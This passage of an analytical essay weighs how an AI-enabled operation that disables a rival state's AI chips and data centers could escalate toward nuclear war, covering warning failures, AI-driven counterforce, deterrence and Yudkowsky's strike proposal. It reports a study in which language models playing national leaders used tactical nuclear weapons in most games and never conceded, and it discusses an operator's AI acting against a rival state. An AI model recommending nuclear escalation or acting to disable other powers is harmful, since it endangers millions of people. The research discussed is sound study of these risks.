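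If the disabled chips include ones that process B's satellite images, B's generals may mistake the sudden loss of information for the start of a nuclear attack. Acton calls this danger "misinterpreted warning". His examples concern armies trying to win a conventional war, but even if A is not fighting a war, its attack would look much the same to B.

Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window". A state may plan to survive a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before launch or shooting them down in flight, and it needs working sensors for both. If it is losing those sensors, it may want to attack while it still can.

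Nuclear command systems are probably hard to damage by accident. Militaries keep them apart from ordinary networks, and much of the equipment is old. One American system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear weapons themselves are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. Destroying B's AI chips would probably not stop a launch order.

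But B might not be sure of that in the first hours. In October 2010, an American base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes because of a faulty circuit card. Nobody mistook it for the start of a war. If B had a similar failure on the day of the operation, its officers would have good reason to suspect A.

A could try to spare any chips that B's nuclear forces relied on. But A would have to spy on B's nuclear systems to find those chips, and B might take the spying as preparation for a disarming attack.

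### Could the operator's AI disarm B?

B's leaders might worry more about what A's AI would do next than about the chips they had lost. As long as B has a second-strike capability, any nuclear attack by A would bring devastating retaliation. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed how AI might remove this deterrent. A might use AI to find and destroy all of B's nuclear weapons at once, cut the networks that carry launch orders, or build defenses good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

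*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could make effective defense against nuclear missiles possible by the mid-2030s. The argument is mainly about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. But much of the price of military equipment is engineering and paperwork, which AI could do. If that cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the country with the AI could build defenses faster than its rival could build missiles.

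He expects cheap satellites to do much of the searching. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, lasers might find one within 200 meters of the surface, and underwater drones could then follow it. The same radar satellites would look for missile launchers on trucks. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he notes that the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of success, so they would stop about 24 warheads if each fired at a different one. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit instead, and estimates that the leader would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead.

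Lalwani and Winter-Levy are much more doubtful. The oceans are enormous, seawater blocks radar, and engineers design submarines to be quieter than their surroundings. B could add decoys or play recorded submarine noise underwater. It could protect its mobile launchers with netting, dummy vehicles and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI. A also couldn't rehearse the attack on the real targets, so its president would have to risk the country on an untested system.

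The attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose B has ten submarines at sea and A has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, A destroys all ten only about 60% of the time. To be 99% sure of destroying all ten, A would need a 99.9% chance against each. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If one surviving submarine fired 100, a missile defense that stopped 95% would let five through.

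Pimpale and the skeptics disagree mostly about speed. Pimpale argues that the leader's AI would overcome each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent another. Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous "windows of vulnerability" could open if AI improved faster than governments adapted. An operator's AI might also be more capable than the one Pimpale assumes, which automates office work and programming but need not be superintelligent. Even so, A would have to manufacture and launch the satellites and interceptors, and B could watch this happen.

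The operation would also make a disarming strike harder. Pimpale finds that such a strike would be easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons and have only a few submarines at sea. Once A had wrecked B's data centers, B would probably send its launchers into the countryside and more submarines to sea.

A disarming strike soon after the operation therefore seems unlikely, unless A's AI invents something nobody has foreseen. An attack on the networks that carry launch orders is more plausible, and Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider those networks the weaker point. B would be hard to reassure about this, because A could improve its analysis of existing intelligence without building anything visible, and B would just have watched A's AI do something B had probably thought impossible.

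If B believed it would soon lose its second-strike capability, it would want to act early. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. But B's first target would probably be A's data centers, which it could attack with conventional weapons. B could also make its own missiles harder to stop by letting commanders launch without the president's approval, or by building what Goldstein and Salib call a "dead hand", which fires automatically unless somebody keeps canceling the order. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind in the 1980s. These steps would make a disarming strike less tempting for A, but would also make an accidental launch more likely.

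### From a bombed data center to general war

A could respond with nuclear weapons before B's weapons landed. If A were the United States and B were China, a missile aimed at Colossus 2 in Memphis would have to fly more than 11,000 kilometers. Almost all the Chinese missiles with that range carry nuclear warheads, and the United States couldn't tell from radar whether this one did. If A were Russia, two more of the conditions in the 2024 principles would be relevant. The principles allow Russia to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking its territory, or that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have crossed its border. Neither condition requires the attacking weapons to be nuclear.

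If the missile turned out to be conventional, A would still want to prevent the next one, so it might bomb B's launchers. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes Acton's warning that American forces might destroy nuclear DF-26s they believed were conventional. A would then be destroying part of B's nuclear force without intending to, and B's commanders might think they had to use their remaining nuclear weapons or lose them.

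The losing side might also try a small nuclear attack to frighten the other into stopping, as France's single warning shot is meant to do. According to Liang, Colby's review aims to find "rationally employable, limited options" that would stop a conflict from escalating. Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues, however, that nobody can guarantee a nuclear exchange will stay small.

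Nuclear states have fought each other directly a few times but have never used nuclear weapons against each other. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days, hit several air bases, and agreed to a ceasefire. Neither was trying to take away a technology the other thought would decide its future, so A and B might find it harder to stop.

### Error and haste

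On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he didn't think the United States would start a nuclear war with only five. He was right, but an officer in B would have more reason to believe a similar warning.

The operation could make a false alarm far more convincing to B's officers, even if the warning system stayed the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that on an ordinary day the chance of a real attack is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in 10,000. If the alarm goes off, there is only about a 1% chance that the attack is real. If the officers put the chance of an attack that day at one in 1,000 after the operation, they would judge the same alarm about 91% likely to be real.

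B might also have very little time to check. Pimpale estimates that missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to understand the warning and order a response. The Arms Control Association argues that American plans to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch already encourage Russia and China to fire sooner in a crisis.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), an experiment on cyber threats to nuclear command, suggests that fear is not the main danger. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players act as national leaders in a fictional crisis between two nuclear states. The game had four versions, which varied whether a team had secret cyber access to its rival's nuclear command system and whether it knew that its own system might be vulnerable.

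Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but were more inclined to automate their forces or let commanders launch without further orders. Teams with access to the enemy's system behaved more worryingly. They trusted that access too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. So the first dangerous move might come from A, which, if confident in its AI, might try to disable B's nuclear command to prevent retaliation. B might then fire whatever weapons it had left. However, the players were not real leaders, and none had just lost most of their country's AI.

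In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders instead, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the affected player was told that this was an accident.

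The models used at least tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games: Claude in 86%, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident made an already extreme choice worse. None of the models picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. B would face a deadline too if it thought A's AI would soon be unstoppable. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

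These results are poor evidence about what governments would do. No real cities were at risk, and the models used nuclear weapons in most of their games, which no leader has done since 1945. Payne wants researchers to calibrate such simulations against what they know about human reasoning. He also cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

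The simulations are better evidence about the advice B's officials might get if they asked an AI what to do. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* reports that the United States promised in May 2026 to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. That safeguard can fail, since the analyst who produced the false report about the Chinese ship was also in the loop.

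### Yudkowsky's argument for accepting some nuclear risk

In a March 2023 *TIME* essay, Yudkowsky argued that governments should agree to ban large AI training runs and be ready to bomb a data center that broke the ban, even in a country that had not signed. He wanted allied nuclear powers to say openly that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop such training. His premise, as in *AGI Ruin*, is that the resulting AI would kill everyone on both sides of the dispute.

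Many readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional ones, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other country's response. He still supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. In his example, Britain, the United States and China believe that a Russian data center could kill everyone, and Russia threatens to answer any attack on it with nuclear weapons. He thinks the three countries should destroy it anyway, and should say so well in advance so that Russia doesn't expect them to back down. He argues that unclear warnings helped to start both world wars.

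The argument depends heavily on how dangerous the data center is. If bombing it had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity, the expected loss would be 2.5% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, the strike would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. On Yudkowsky's view of the danger, it easily could, provided the alliance could also stop everyone else from building the same thing. Someone who thought the data center added one percentage point to the risk should oppose bombing it, unless they also gave great weight to future generations.

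Critics also pointed out that treaties normally bind only the states that join them. Yudkowsky agreed that striking an outsider would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Clear warnings prevent a war only if one side backs down, and both sides would find that harder if the allies had publicly promised to bomb and Russia to reply with nuclear weapons.

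His proposal, like MIRI's draft agreement, would give the target a warning and a way to avoid the strike, so nuclear retaliation should be less likely than after A's operation.

### Reasons to expect no nuclear use

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even though the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and still held part of it that November, when Russia loosened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons. Russia drove most of them out over the following months with conventional forces. Since the invasion didn't lead Russia to use nuclear weapons, the loss of computers might not either.

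Researchers disagree about whether leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons for moral reasons or because the weapons were seldom useful. Public opinion may not restrain leaders much. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that about 60% of Americans would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Pimpale writes that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make such a strike easier to order.

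Fear of retaliation is a stronger reason for restraint. Suppose the harm to B would be 100 from a nuclear war and 40 from living under A's domination. Even if B is certain that using nuclear weapons would prevent domination and that nothing else would, it should hold back unless the chance of a nuclear reply is below 40%. If A's arsenal is intact, the chance is probably much higher. But if B expects A to destroy it anyway, the harm from holding back is also 100, so the threat of a nuclear reply gives B little reason for restraint.

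Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are very high. The United States couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but it could over an invasion of its own territory. The stakes for B would fall between these two cases, closer to an invasion of its own territory if B's leaders believed that A's AI would soon overthrow them.

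Nuclear weapons make even less sense against a private operator, which has no territory or population of its own. B would have to kill people in A who had nothing to do with the company, and A would probably retaliate with nuclear weapons even though its government had not ordered the operation. France's policy covers only aggression by states, so it wouldn't apply to a company acting alone.

This also means that B can't deter the company the way it deters A. The company's managers may reasonably assume that nobody will start a nuclear war over what they do. B would have to threaten A's government instead, for example by warning that it will treat the AI as A's own weapon unless A shuts it down.
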